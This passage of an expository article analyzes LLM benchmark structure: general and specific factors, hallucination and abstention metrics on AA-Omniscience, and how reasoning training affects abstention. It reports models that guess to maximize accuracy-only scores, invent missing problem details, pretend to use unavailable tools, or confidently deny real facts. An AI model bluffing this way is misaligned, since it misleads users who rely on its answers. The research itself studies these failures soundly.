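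There may also be a second dimension. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a principal component analysis of benchmark scores, checked with a parallel analysis, produced one large component, a second that was borderline significant, and others no larger than noise. Models that score high on the second component are relatively good at agentic tasks and relatively bad at vision and mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models fit that description.

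Because the second component is uncorrelated with the first, it can only describe strengths and weaknesses relative to what the general score predicts. A model with a lot of "Claudiness" can still beat most others at mathematics if its general capability is high enough. A developer that concentrates on agents will produce a family of models with a similar profile, and that profile can appear in the data as a dimension whether or not it corresponds to a distinct ability.

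### Eight skills from 44 tasks

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. They tested 60 models on 44 tasks, ranging from grammar to legal and medical questions, and extracted eight factors, with labels such as general language understanding, long-document comprehension, precision and fidelity, and graduate-level reasoning. The factors were stable when they left out 30% of the models at random, each rotating by less than 14 degrees on average.

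A general factor could still exist, because the method would have hidden it. Maimon and colleagues described a rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated. If a general ability raises scores on all 44 tasks, such a rotation spreads it over the eight factors, and it can't show up as a correlation between them. The researchers also chose the number of factors partly by the old rule of keeping those with eigenvalues above 1, and some of the eight are weak. The strongest loading on "social and ethical judgment" is 0.38, so that factor explains at most about 14% of the variance in any task.

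In their comparison, a plain average of the task scores matched human preferences more closely than the average of the eight skill scores did. Chatbot Arena rates models by having people vote between the responses of two anonymous models. For the 13 models with both kinds of score, the correlation with the Arena ranking was about 0.86 for the task average and 0.73 for the skill average. The eight skills may still be useful for describing how two models with the same rating differ.

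Truthfulness also grouped with different abilities in different studies. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, loaded at 1.03 on the reasoning factor in the analysis by Burnell and colleagues. Maimon and colleagues used a version in which models write out their answers, and it grouped with instruction following. The difference may come from the format, the models or the factor rotation, but whatever the cause, one benchmark is not enough to establish which factor truthfulness belongs to.

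### General and specific factors on a large leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues had data on far more models. They used the Open LLM Leaderboard, the company Hugging Face's public ranking of models that anyone can download. It had 4,287 entries by March 2025, many of them modified copies of the same few models. The leaderboard uses six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, the harder reasoning tasks from the BBH collection, the most difficult level of the MATH test, IFEval for instruction following, and MuSR for "soft" reasoning, in which a model combines pieces of information without strict logic. Together the benchmarks contain more than 20,000 items, too many to analyze at once, so Hardy and colleagues drew 400 small random samples of items and fitted six structures to them.

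| Structure | RMSEA | CFI | AUC on held-out responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchy | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors, one per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific factors | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

The preferred structure is the ordinary bifactor one, which has a general factor and one specific factor per benchmark and gives the best balance of fit and prediction. Independent factors predict held-out responses as well as the bifactor structure does but get the correlations badly wrong. A leaderboard that treats each benchmark as a separate ability implies this independent structure. A single general factor does surprisingly well for such a simple structure, but the bifactor structure fits significantly better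 in every sample.

The preferred structure was only the best of the six tested, and none of them reached a CFI of 0.95. Hardy and colleagues found that all six underestimated how strongly items from different benchmarks correlate, so the benchmarks share something that even a general factor doesn't capture. They also warn that bifactor analyses of human data tend to exaggerate the general factor, and note that nobody has studied whether the same happens with language models.

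The specific factors were harder to measure than the general factor. On held-out data, the general factor had a measurement reliability of 0.85, compared with 0.68 for the factor specific to instruction following, 0.62 for mathematics, and between 0.25 and 0.29 for the other four benchmarks. These figures come from small samples of items and would be higher for the full benchmarks. Still, once the general factor is known, a handful of GPQA or BBH items adds very little information about a model, which supports the one-dimensional view for most of this leaderboard.

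Instruction following is the clearest exception. Hardy and colleagues estimated how each factor changes with model size and with the way the model was trained. The table gives the estimated change, in units of the latent scale, for a tenfold increase in parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) and for the leaderboard's label for instruction-tuned models:

| Factor | Tenfold more parameters | Instruction tuning |
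|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 | −0.22 |
| MMLU-Pro, specific | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| MATH, specific | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| GPQA, specific | 0.07 | −0.66 |
| MuSR, specific | 0.04 | −1.03 |
| BBH, specific | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| IFEval, specific | −0.08 | 1.82 |

The general factor tracks model size closely, and knowledge, as measured by MMLU-Pro, tracks it less closely. Bigger models follow instructions better only because they are more capable in general. Instruction tuning gives a large further boost to instruction following that size does not.

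Instruction tuning is also associated with worse soft reasoning. Models with the leaderboard's other training labels (chat, merged and untuned) all score lower on the instruction-following factor and higher on the soft-reasoning factor. Hardy and colleagues suggest a possible trade-off between the two. However, the soft-reasoning estimate for instruction tuning varied a lot between item samples, and the data are observational. Developers who use instruction tuning may also differ in other choices, such as which model they start from, so the table can't prove that tuning damages soft reasoning. It does show that a general factor can dominate a leaderboard while a particular behaviour depends mainly on how developers train their models.

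### How the general factor changes the ranking

Hardy and colleagues then ranked the models by the general factor alone and compared the result with the published leaderboard. The two rankings were similar, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86. Kendall's τ was 0.66, which implies that about 17% of model pairs appear in opposite order in the two rankings.

Only one of the roughly 43 models in the leaderboard's top 1% was still there when ranked by the general factor. About 90% of models stayed within the top tenth. The order was much more stable at the bottom, where 64% of the lowest 1% stayed in that group.

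Luck alone is unlikely to explain a collapse like this one, though it always contributes to the very best scores. If the two rankings were related in the same way at every level, as in a bivariate normal distribution with the same Spearman correlation, about half of the top 1% would stay in the top 1%. Hardy and colleagues attribute the instability to noise from the wider leaderboard, such as differences in how contributors train and submit their models. Tuning probably contributes too, because the published score is an average of six benchmarks, and a contributor can gain places by improving instruction following without making the model better in general. The leaders would then be the models helped most by specific factors.

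A strong general factor makes a leaderboard reliable for telling good models from mediocre ones. It is less help to buyers, who use leaderboards most, because they usually choose among the top few models, where differences in general capability are small and other differences matter more. Ranking models by the general factor is also imperfect, because the ranking has measurement error and leaves out, by design, abilities that a buyer may want.

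### Behaviour that the tests never reward

A factor analysis can only find traits that affect the scores it analyzes. The ten benchmarks of Haznitrama and colleagues and the six of Hardy and colleagues all reward right answers, working code, completed tasks or obedience to instructions. On a question-and-answer benchmark of this kind, a model's expected score is

score = k + (1 − k) × q × c

where k is the share of questions it can answer, q is how often it guesses when it can't, and c is the chance that a guess is right. A model that abstains whenever it doesn't know the answer has q = 0, and one that always makes something up has q = 1.

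AIME has 1,000 possible answers, so c for a blind guess is 0.001. Suppose two models can each solve 60% of the problems, and on the rest one always guesses and the other always abstains. The guesser scores 60.04% and the abstainer 60%, so no analysis of AIME scores could tell them apart. GPQA offers four options, so c is 0.25, and two such models that can each solve 60% of its questions would score 70% and 60%. The scores now differ, but abstention looks like a lack of ability. If every model always guesses, q doesn't vary and can't affect any correlation.

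So a general factor that explains 75% of the variance is compatible with any relationship between capability and abstention. The ten loadings would look the same whether the most capable models were the most willing to admit ignorance or the least. The factor is better evidence about reasoning and factual knowledge, because several of the benchmarks reward both, but even there it reflects accuracy rather than factuality.

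Adding one abstention benchmark wouldn't necessarily reveal a second factor. Suppose Haznitrama and colleagues had included one that was uncorrelated with the other ten. The general factor's share of the variance would have fallen only from 75% to 68%. The new benchmark would have contributed an eigenvalue of 1, below the roughly 1.3 expected for the second eigenvalue of random data with 156 models and 11 benchmarks, so parallel analysis would still have kept one factor. Only the new benchmark's near-zero loading on that factor would have hinted that abstention was separate. With three such benchmarks that correlated with each other at 0.7, the second eigenvalue would have been 2.4, and parallel analysis would have found two factors.

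## Why knowing the answer and declining to guess come apart

Three things determine whether a language model answers a factual question correctly, answers it wrongly or abstains:

- knowledge, the share of questions on which the model's best guess would be right
- self-discrimination, how well the model's confidence separates its right guesses from its wrong ones
- the threshold, how confident the model has to be before it answers.

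Confidence here means an estimated probability that an answer is right. Researchers can get this estimate from the probabilities a model assigns to the words in its answer, from how often it repeats the answer when they ask again, or by asking it for a number.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, distinguish what a model knows from its awareness of where that knowledge ends. They argue that most progress on factual questions has come from adding knowledge. They call this awareness "discrimination", but "self-discrimination" is a safer name because this property of a model is unrelated to the discrimination of an item in IRT.

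### Moving only the threshold

Suppose a model's best guess is right on 60 of 100 questions. Suppose also that its confidence is calibrated, meaning it is right on 90% of the questions where its confidence is 90%, and likewise at other levels.

| Confidence | Questions | Right if answered | Wrong if answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 16 |

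The developer can now choose a threshold. The net score is again right answers minus wrong ones.

| Answers only if confidence exceeds | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 20 |
| 30% | 56 | 24 | 20 | 55% | 32 |
| 50% | 48 | 12 | 40 | 23% | 36 |
| 80% | 36 | 4 | 60 | 6% | 32 |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row, but its hallucination rate falls from 100% to 6% as the threshold for answering rises. Two entries at opposite ends of a hallucination leaderboard could therefore be the same model with different thresholds. Accuracy also falls, from 60% to 36%, so it equals the model's knowledge only if the model always answers.

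No threshold gives this model 60 right answers and no wrong ones, because that would take perfect self-discrimination. Yona and colleagues use a case at the other extreme to show that calibration isn't enough. A model that is 60% confident about every question, and right on 60% of them, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding when to abstain. It can either answer everything and get a net score of 20, or answer nothing and get 0.

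### How well models recognize their own errors

The usual measure of self-discrimination is the AUC, here the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The invented model's AUC of 0.82 is realistic. Yona and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of factual question-answering and found that most values fell between 0.70 and 0.85. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies.

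At these values, a model that withholds answers to avoid errors also withholds many correct ones. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model that always answers is wrong on 25% of questions, and its developer wants to cut that to 5%. With an AUC of 0.71, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reach that target. With an AUC of 0.85 it withholds about 28%, and the share falls below 5% only when the AUC is 0.95 or more. Yona and colleagues conjecture that language models may be fundamentally unable to separate their truths from their errors perfectly. They cite studies in which models were wrong with high confidence, and others in which detectors trained to identify truthfulness from a model's internal states failed on new kinds of question.

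Perfectly separating right answers from wrong ones by confidence may well be impossible, but Gemini 4 Argon's results suggest that models can now exceed an AUC of 0.85. Argon answered 48 questions per hundred correctly and about 2 wrongly. No model on the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis got more than 68% right, so suppose Argon's best guesses would be right on 70%. It would then have withheld 22 of its 70 right answers and 28 of its 30 wrong ones. If the confidence of right and wrong answers follows two normal curves of equal width, this implies an AUC of about 0.92. That estimate depends heavily on the assumed 70%. If Argon's best guesses would be right on 80% of questions, the AUC would be 0.86.

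### The IRTree model

Psychometricians already had a version of this problem, because people skip exam questions. One solution is the IRTree, a family of models that Paul De Boeck and Ivailo Partchev described in 2012. It breaks a response into a series of steps and gives each step its own IRT equation. Dries Debeer, Rianne Janssen and De Boeck applied it to skipped questions in 2017. For a factual question, one equation covers whether the model answers and another covers whether an attempted answer is right:

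P(answers) = σ(a′(η − b′))

P(right, given that it answers) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here η (eta) is the model's willingness to answer, and θ is its ability to get the attempted questions right. The item has a separate discrimination and difficulty for each step, because a question can tempt models to answer without being easy. Multiplying along the branches gives the probability of each outcome:

- abstains: 1 − P(answers)
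- right: P(answers) × P(right, given that it answers)
- wrong: P(answers) × (1 − P(right, given that it answers))

Consider an item with a = a′ = 1 and b = b′ = 0. Model M is more likely than model N to attempt an answer (η = 2 versus η = 0) but has less knowledge (θ = 0 versus θ = 2).

| Model | Abstains | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 12% | 44% | 44% |
| N | 50% | 44% | 6% |

M gives about seven times as many wrong answers as N, but a benchmark that scores both abstentions and wrong answers as zero gives both models 44%. The analyst sees only the product of the two probabilities and can't tell which is high.

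An analyst who keeps the three outcomes separate can use the tree to test whether reliability is a single trait. Fitting the tree to many language models gives an estimate of the correlation between η and θ. If the correlation were close to 1 or −1, one number per model would describe both steps almost completely. If it were near zero, willingness to answer and ability to answer correctly would be separate traits.

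However, an IRTree has two traits per model, and a factual answer depends on three things. In the threshold example, the share of attempted answers that are right rises from 60% to 90% as the threshold goes up, although the model's knowledge doesn't change. If the items are equally difficult and have a = 1, the tree gives the strictest version a θ 1.8 units higher than that of the version that always answers. In real data, item difficulties correct for some of this, because models tend to skip the questions that are hard for everyone. But models also differ in which obscure facts they have learned, and the tree can't correct for that. It is safer to run the benchmark twice, once with abstention allowed and once with an instruction to always guess, because the forced run measures knowledge directly.

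### AA-Omniscience and its three metrics

AA-Omniscience keeps abstentions and errors apart. Jackson and colleagues built the original 6,000 questions with an automated agent that used GPT-5 to write them from authoritative sources. The agent discarded ambiguous questions, and the team tested the rest on models from many developers to make sure they were hard enough. If C, P, W and D are the numbers of correct, partially correct, wrong and declined answers, and N is the total number of questions, the three metrics are:

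accuracy = C / N

hallucination rate = W / (P + W + D)

net score = 100 × (C − W) / N

Jackson and colleagues called the net score the Omniscience Index. Any two of the metrics determine the third. If accuracy and the hallucination rate are percentages,

net score = accuracy − hallucination rate × (100 − accuracy) / 100

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions the model got right, so it doesn't show how often a user gets a wrong answer. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% accuracy and a 26% hallucination rate, which means about 22 wrong answers per hundred questions. A model with 70% accuracy would need a 73% hallucination rate to give as many.

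Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025 had a net score above zero, meaning that they gave more correct answers than wrong ones. Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%. Their hallucination rates, the share of the remaining questions that they answered wrongly, were 64% and 81%, so they gave about 39 and 49 wrong answers per hundred questions. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% but gave only about 31 wrong answers, which put it in first place with a net score of 4.8. Claude 4.5 Haiku also finished above GPT-5, with less than half its accuracy.

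Among models of known size, bigger ones had higher accuracy but not consistently lower hallucination rates. A single trait that grew with size would have improved both. A model's position on the strongest general factor in the literature doesn't reliably predict its net score on AA-Omniscience either. Haznitrama and colleagues found that factor in the same ten benchmarks that at the time made up Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmark scores. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index and badly on AA-Omniscience, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did the reverse.

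### Leading models in autumn 2026

The current version of the test, v1.1, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it leaves out questions that had become too easy and the 600 that were already public, so scores aren't comparable with the 2025 results. These were four of the strongest models on it around the start of November:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong answers per hundred |
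|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 11% | 54 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 48 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% | 46 | 22 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 46 | 2 |

Artificial Analysis supplied two of the three metrics for each model. The formula above gives the missing accuracy figures for Carbon and Opus and the missing hallucination rate for Fable. Across the four models, which all had the same instructions, accuracy varies by 20 percentage points and the hallucination rate by 65.

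In this group, the models with higher accuracy also have higher hallucination rates. Differences in their thresholds for answering could explain this, since a model that guesses more often gets more answers right and more wrong. Four models from two developers are too few to establish a general pattern.

Comparisons between successive models from one developer are more informative, because the models have more in common. These comparisons all predate v1.1. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. A higher threshold for answering can't explain this alone, because it turns answers into abstentions, which can remove right answers but not add them. GPT-6 Astra must also have more knowledge, better self-discrimination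 or both.

Anthropic's models showed the opposite pattern. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 had a higher accuracy than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) and a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). Per hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the net score didn't change. A lower threshold for answering would have this effect if Fable 5 had been withholding guesses with about a 50% chance of being right. New knowledge combined with more guessing could have the same effect, and we can't tell from the published totals which happened. Similarly, The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 gained 7 points on AA-Omniscience over Opus 4.8 while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

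All three upgrades improved test performance somewhat, but only one lowered the hallucination rate. If factuality and abstention were one trait, more factual models would also be better at abstaining.

### The Intelligence Index includes AA-Omniscience

Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index includes AA-Omniscience, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate). A correlation between the index and either metric is therefore partly a correlation of the metric with itself, which complicates comparisons of these results with general capability. The 2025 comparison didn't have this problem.

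The weights are big enough to affect the order of the leading models. In the threshold example, the two components together add 6.0 points to the index when the model always answers and 8.6 when it answers only above 50% confidence, a gain of 2.6 points without any increase in what the model knows or can do. By comparison, Gemini 4 Neon took third place on the index with 61 points, one more than Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Argon matched GPT-6 Astra at 53 points on an earlier version of the index, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed Argon's gains partly to fewer hallucinations.

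A model can still rank at the top with a high hallucination rate. In September, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.1 joint first on an earlier version, although its hallucination rate was about 73%.

### How the penalty decides the order

The order of two models can depend on the penalty for a wrong answer, as it did for Fable 5.1 and Argon. Suppose model A has an accuracy of 55% and a hallucination rate of 80%, and model B has 45% and 25%. Leaving partial answers aside, A gives 0.80 × 45 = 36 wrong answers per hundred questions and B gives 0.25 × 55 = 13.75. If each wrong answer costs λ (lambda) points, the scores are:

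A: 55 − 36λ

B: 45 − 13.75λ

With a penalty of 1, B wins by 31.25 to 19. With no penalty, the scores are the accuracies and A wins by 55 to 45. The scores are equal when 10 = 22.25λ, where λ is the penalty, so the order flips at about 0.45. Jackson and colleagues suggested that a future version of their test could use a penalty of 0.5, at which B would still win, but only by 38.1 to 37.

The penalty also determines when a model should answer. If it has a probability p of being right, it can expect to gain p points from right answers and lose λ(1 − p) from wrong ones. Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better when

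p − λ(1 − p) > 0, which is the same as p > λ / (1 + λ)

| Penalty per wrong answer | Answer only if confidence exceeds | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 55 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 37 | 38.1 |
| 1 | 50% | 19 | 31.25 |
| 3 | 75% | −53 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 90% | −269 | −78.75 |

With a penalty of 9, both models score lower than a program that declines every question. A penalty that high might suit a pharmacist who checks drug doses, while someone collecting ideas for a pub quiz may not mind wrong answers. Neither model is usable for the pharmacist at its current threshold, regardless of its knowledge.

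The rule also shows that this reversal could occur even if A and B had identical knowledge and identical self-discrimination. A gives 10 more right answers than B and 22.25 more wrong ones. If B is A with a stricter threshold, those 32.25 extra answers are the guesses that B withholds, and 31% of them are right. The two models tie at a penalty of 0.45, where the rule is to answer when confidence is above 0.45 / 1.45, which is also 31%. The extra guesses therefore raise A's score on average only when the penalty is below 0.45.

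### Why accuracy-only scoring rewards guessing

A test that reports only accuracy does not penalize wrong answers, so a model maximizes its expected score by answering whenever it has any chance of being right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response on any test that gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, whatever the model believes about the correct answer.

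Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why hallucinations survive the later stages of training, even though developers try to remove them. Developers tune their models to do well on prominent benchmarks, which reward bluffing, much as exams do. The researchers checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including all six in the Open LLM Leaderboard, gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, though its rubric may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair response that contains a falsehood.

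Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. Blind guesses at birthdays or AIME answers would add almost nothing to a benchmark score, but few guesses are completely blind. In the threshold example, the model is less than 50% confident on 40 questions but would get 12 of them right. Guessing on all 40 raises its accuracy from 48% to 60%, which is more than the difference between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1.

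The proof shows that guessing maximizes the score, but it doesn't show how much benchmark scores led developers to produce models that guess, which is an empirical question. GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on the Intelligence Index while roughly halving its predecessor's hallucination rate, so developers can reduce guessing and stay competitive. But Kalai and colleagues would also expect this result if the main leaderboards began to penalize wrong answers, as the index now does.

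Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, distinguishes three things that can encourage or discourage guessing: training rewards, the benchmarks used to rank finished models, and companies' product decisions. Changing a benchmark's scoring mainly affects the ranking, and it affects training only if developers also train on the benchmark. Ravikumar therefore considers scoring reforms necessary but not sufficient.

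### Is the threshold a trait or a policy?

A buyer can't add facts to a model by rewording the prompt, but rewording may change how readily the model guesses. If so, the hallucination rate on a leaderboard measures the model's default behavior and is a poor guide to what it would do under other instructions.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in the prompt. The prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, because a wrong answer loses 9 points while "I don't know" scores 0. They argue that a single model could then be the best at every threshold. If the prompt doesn't state the threshold, a trade-off is unavoidable, and only a model that is always right could be best for everyone. The AA-Omniscience prompt states no threshold. It says that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, but not how much better, so the threshold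 each model uses depends on its training.

Some evidence suggests that the threshold behaves like a trait. Under one fixed prompt, hallucination rates ranged from 4% to 69% among the four models above. Random variation between runs doesn't explain this range, since Jackson and colleagues repeated the original test ten times for a sample of models and net scores barely changed. But a policy that developers train into a model would look just as stable. Accuracy changed only slightly in the drop from 92% to 51% between two consecutive OpenAI models, which suggests that developers can change willingness to guess faster than they can add knowledge.

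To separate these possibilities, researchers could give many models the same questions with stated penalties of 0, 1 and 9 for wrong answers and compare their hallucination rates. If every model followed the instructions and the differences between models mostly disappeared, the threshold would be a policy that the prompt controls. If the rates barely moved, the threshold would be much more like a trait. If the rates fell for all models but their order stayed the same, the prompt would set the general level and a stable trait would account for the differences. Kalai and colleagues describe a similar audit, which compares accuracy and error rates across stated thresholds, but leave open whether existing models would pass it.

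A model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones (self-discrimination) limits what any prompt can achieve. A model that is 60% confident in every answer would have to decline every question if told to answer only above 90% confidence. Buyers who can set the threshold should therefore compare models on knowledge and self-discrimination, using accuracy and error rates at several thresholds. The default hallucination rate matters when the buyer can't change the threshold.

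Besides answering or abstaining, models could hedge. Yona and colleagues recommend that models state uncertain answers with a hedge that matches their actual confidence, and would count only confident errors as hallucinations. Such a hedge lets readers set their own threshold for accepting an answer, so a pharmacist can ignore a guess that a quiz player is glad to have. Hedging still depends on self-discrimination, though, because hedging every answer equally doesn't help the reader choose between them.

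## What reasoning ability does for factuality, abstention and confidence

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its final answer. Some models have a thinking mode that users can switch on and off. If reliability were a single trait, a model that got better at reasoning would also get better at stating facts and at declining to answer when it should.

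Comparing the same model with its thinking mode on and off is better evidence of what reasoning does than a correlation across models. Models from different developers differ in size, training data and other ways, and any of those differences could make reasoning and abstention correlate positively or negatively. Switching on a thinking mode leaves the model's weights, and so its stored knowledge, unchanged. Comparing a reasoning model with the instruction-tuned model it started from is nearly as good, although the extra training may change more than reasoning.

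If a version of a model scores higher than the original on reasoning items but lower on abstention items, the two form a rank reversal. If many pairs reverse in the same direction, chance is unlikely to explain it. But we can't infer from these pairs how reasoning and abstention correlate across models. For example, if thinking lowered every model's abstention score by ten points, the models would still rank in the same order on abstention.

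### Abstention falls after reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench from 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions on which a model should abstain. They sorted them into six kinds, shown here with invented examples:

| Kind of question | Why a definite answer is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has established the answer | Is there life elsewhere in the galaxy? |
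| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who is the world chess champion? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on the person | Is jazz better than opera? |
| Underspecified context | A necessary detail is missing | A train leaves at noon at 80 km/h. When does it arrive? |
| Underspecified intent | The question has several meanings | What is the population of Cambridge? |

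The main measure is how often a model abstains on these questions. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the models they were built on, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where s1.1 answered more questions correctly than Qwen did. They often made up the missing information and then solved the completed problem.

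That average covers only two pairs, as Ravikumar notes, but two further experiments support it. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 generate more reasoning, from 512 up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), its accuracy rose, while abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. The DeepSeek model behaved similarly, though results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The first two stages improved abstention on most kinds of question, but the last, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, made it worse.

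AbstentionBench also shows how a correlation across models can mislead. On school mathematics, models that solved more of the complete problems also tended to abstain more on the incomplete ones. That correlation alone would suggest that reasoning training helps with both.

A small language model graded the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Random grading errors can't explain the drop, because they would make two versions of a model look more alike. The grader could explain the drop if it systematically misread the answers of reasoning models.

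### Results from 2026

Most newer studies find the same loss of abstention. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of six models, all of which were warned that information might be missing. The instruction-tuned versions as a group were better at abstaining than at answering, and the reverse was true of every reasoning version. Some of that shift comes from better answers, so its size overstates the loss of abstention.

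*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested language models with questions about features added to the video game Minecraft after the models' training data ended. Thirteen of the models had a thinking mode. Without access to documents, thinking significantly reduced correct abstention in eight of them, by 14 percentage points on average, and significantly increased it in none. In many cases where thinking stopped a model from abstaining, the model instead denied that the feature existed. For example, copper horse armor gives 4 points of protection, but Qwen3 32B in thinking mode replied that no such item existed and that it would therefore give 0.

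Thakur and colleagues count such denials as failures because the model can't know that nobody has added the item. A more lenient rule that counts denials as abstentions changes the result for thinking. The effect also varied between models when they could consult documents.

The effect of reasoning on abstention also depends on the model and the task. On questions about videos, *TRAPSBench* (2026) reports that thinking raised abstention by 4 to 13 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash but lowered it in Qwen3-VL. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family on robot tasks, more reasoning effort reduced abstention. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini recognized that a reported bug did not exist 61.5% of the time at low effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference smaller than the margin of error.

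Reasoning training therefore often reduces abstention, but it doesn't have to. If reliability were a single trait, we would expect a clear gain, but this appears in only one of these models.

### Inventing tools after training on mathematics

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether models admit to lacking a tool. They chose 296 tools and wrote requests that a model can fulfil only with the right one, such as asking for the current time in a particular town. In one condition the model has no tools, and in the other it has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a weather question. A model hallucinates if it pretends to use a missing tool, misuses the irrelevant one or makes up an answer.

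They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that involve no tools. As the model got better at mathematics, it hallucinated more in both conditions. Ravikumar attributes this to the training, which, like accuracy-only benchmarks, gives no reward for declining to answer, so the habit of always answering carries over to tasks where the model should decline.

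In another experiment, Yin and colleagues separated the effect of written reasoning from that of reinforcement learning in general. They trained the same model twice on tool-use tasks, with the same data and rewards, but required only one version to reason in writing before it acted.

| Version | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, irrelevant tool | Reward on tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
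| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

The version that wrote out its reasoning hallucinated much more, but it also learned much more from its training. Its reward rose by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the version without written reasoning. Part of the extra hallucination may therefore come from how much the training changed the model, rather than from the reasoning itself. A general decline in following instructions is a less likely cause, since the IFEval score fell by only 2.6 points.

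Yin and colleagues also compared eight existing pairs of models or modes, including DeepSeek-V3 with R1 and the two versions of Kimi K2. The reasoning version hallucinated more in all 16 comparisons, though some differences were tiny. With no tools available, switching on thinking in Qwen3-8B raised its hallucination rate from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of four requests out of 296. With an irrelevant tool, the rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%.

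### Recalling facts and staying with them

*Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that thinking lets models retrieve simple facts that they almost never produce otherwise, even when there is nothing to work out, as with a question about where a band played its first show. The extra tokens give the model more computation, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) also attributes the benefit mainly to better recall of facts already stored in the weights.

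Thinking can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) found this by comparing the same models with and without thinking. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found higher error rates in reasoning models than in their ordinary counterparts on three hallucination benchmarks.

The training method may explain why these results conflict. According to *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025), models that first learn from worked examples and then go through reinforcement learning generally hallucinate less. Models that skip either stage tend to hallucinate more. Both reasoning models in the AbstentionBench pairs had learned only from worked examples, which could account for part of the 24% drop. But a skipped stage can't explain the result with Tülu 3, which went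 through both stages and abstained less after the second.

Factuality also looks partly separate within the reasoning itself. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, had GPT-4o-mini rate the written reasoning of nine models on six benchmarks. It gave scores from 1 to 5 for four qualities:

- faithfulness, meaning that the reasoning is consistent and takes no hidden shortcuts
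- coherence, meaning that each step follows from the last
- utility, meaning that each step helps to solve the problem
- factuality, meaning that the reasoning sticks to the problem as given and invents nothing.

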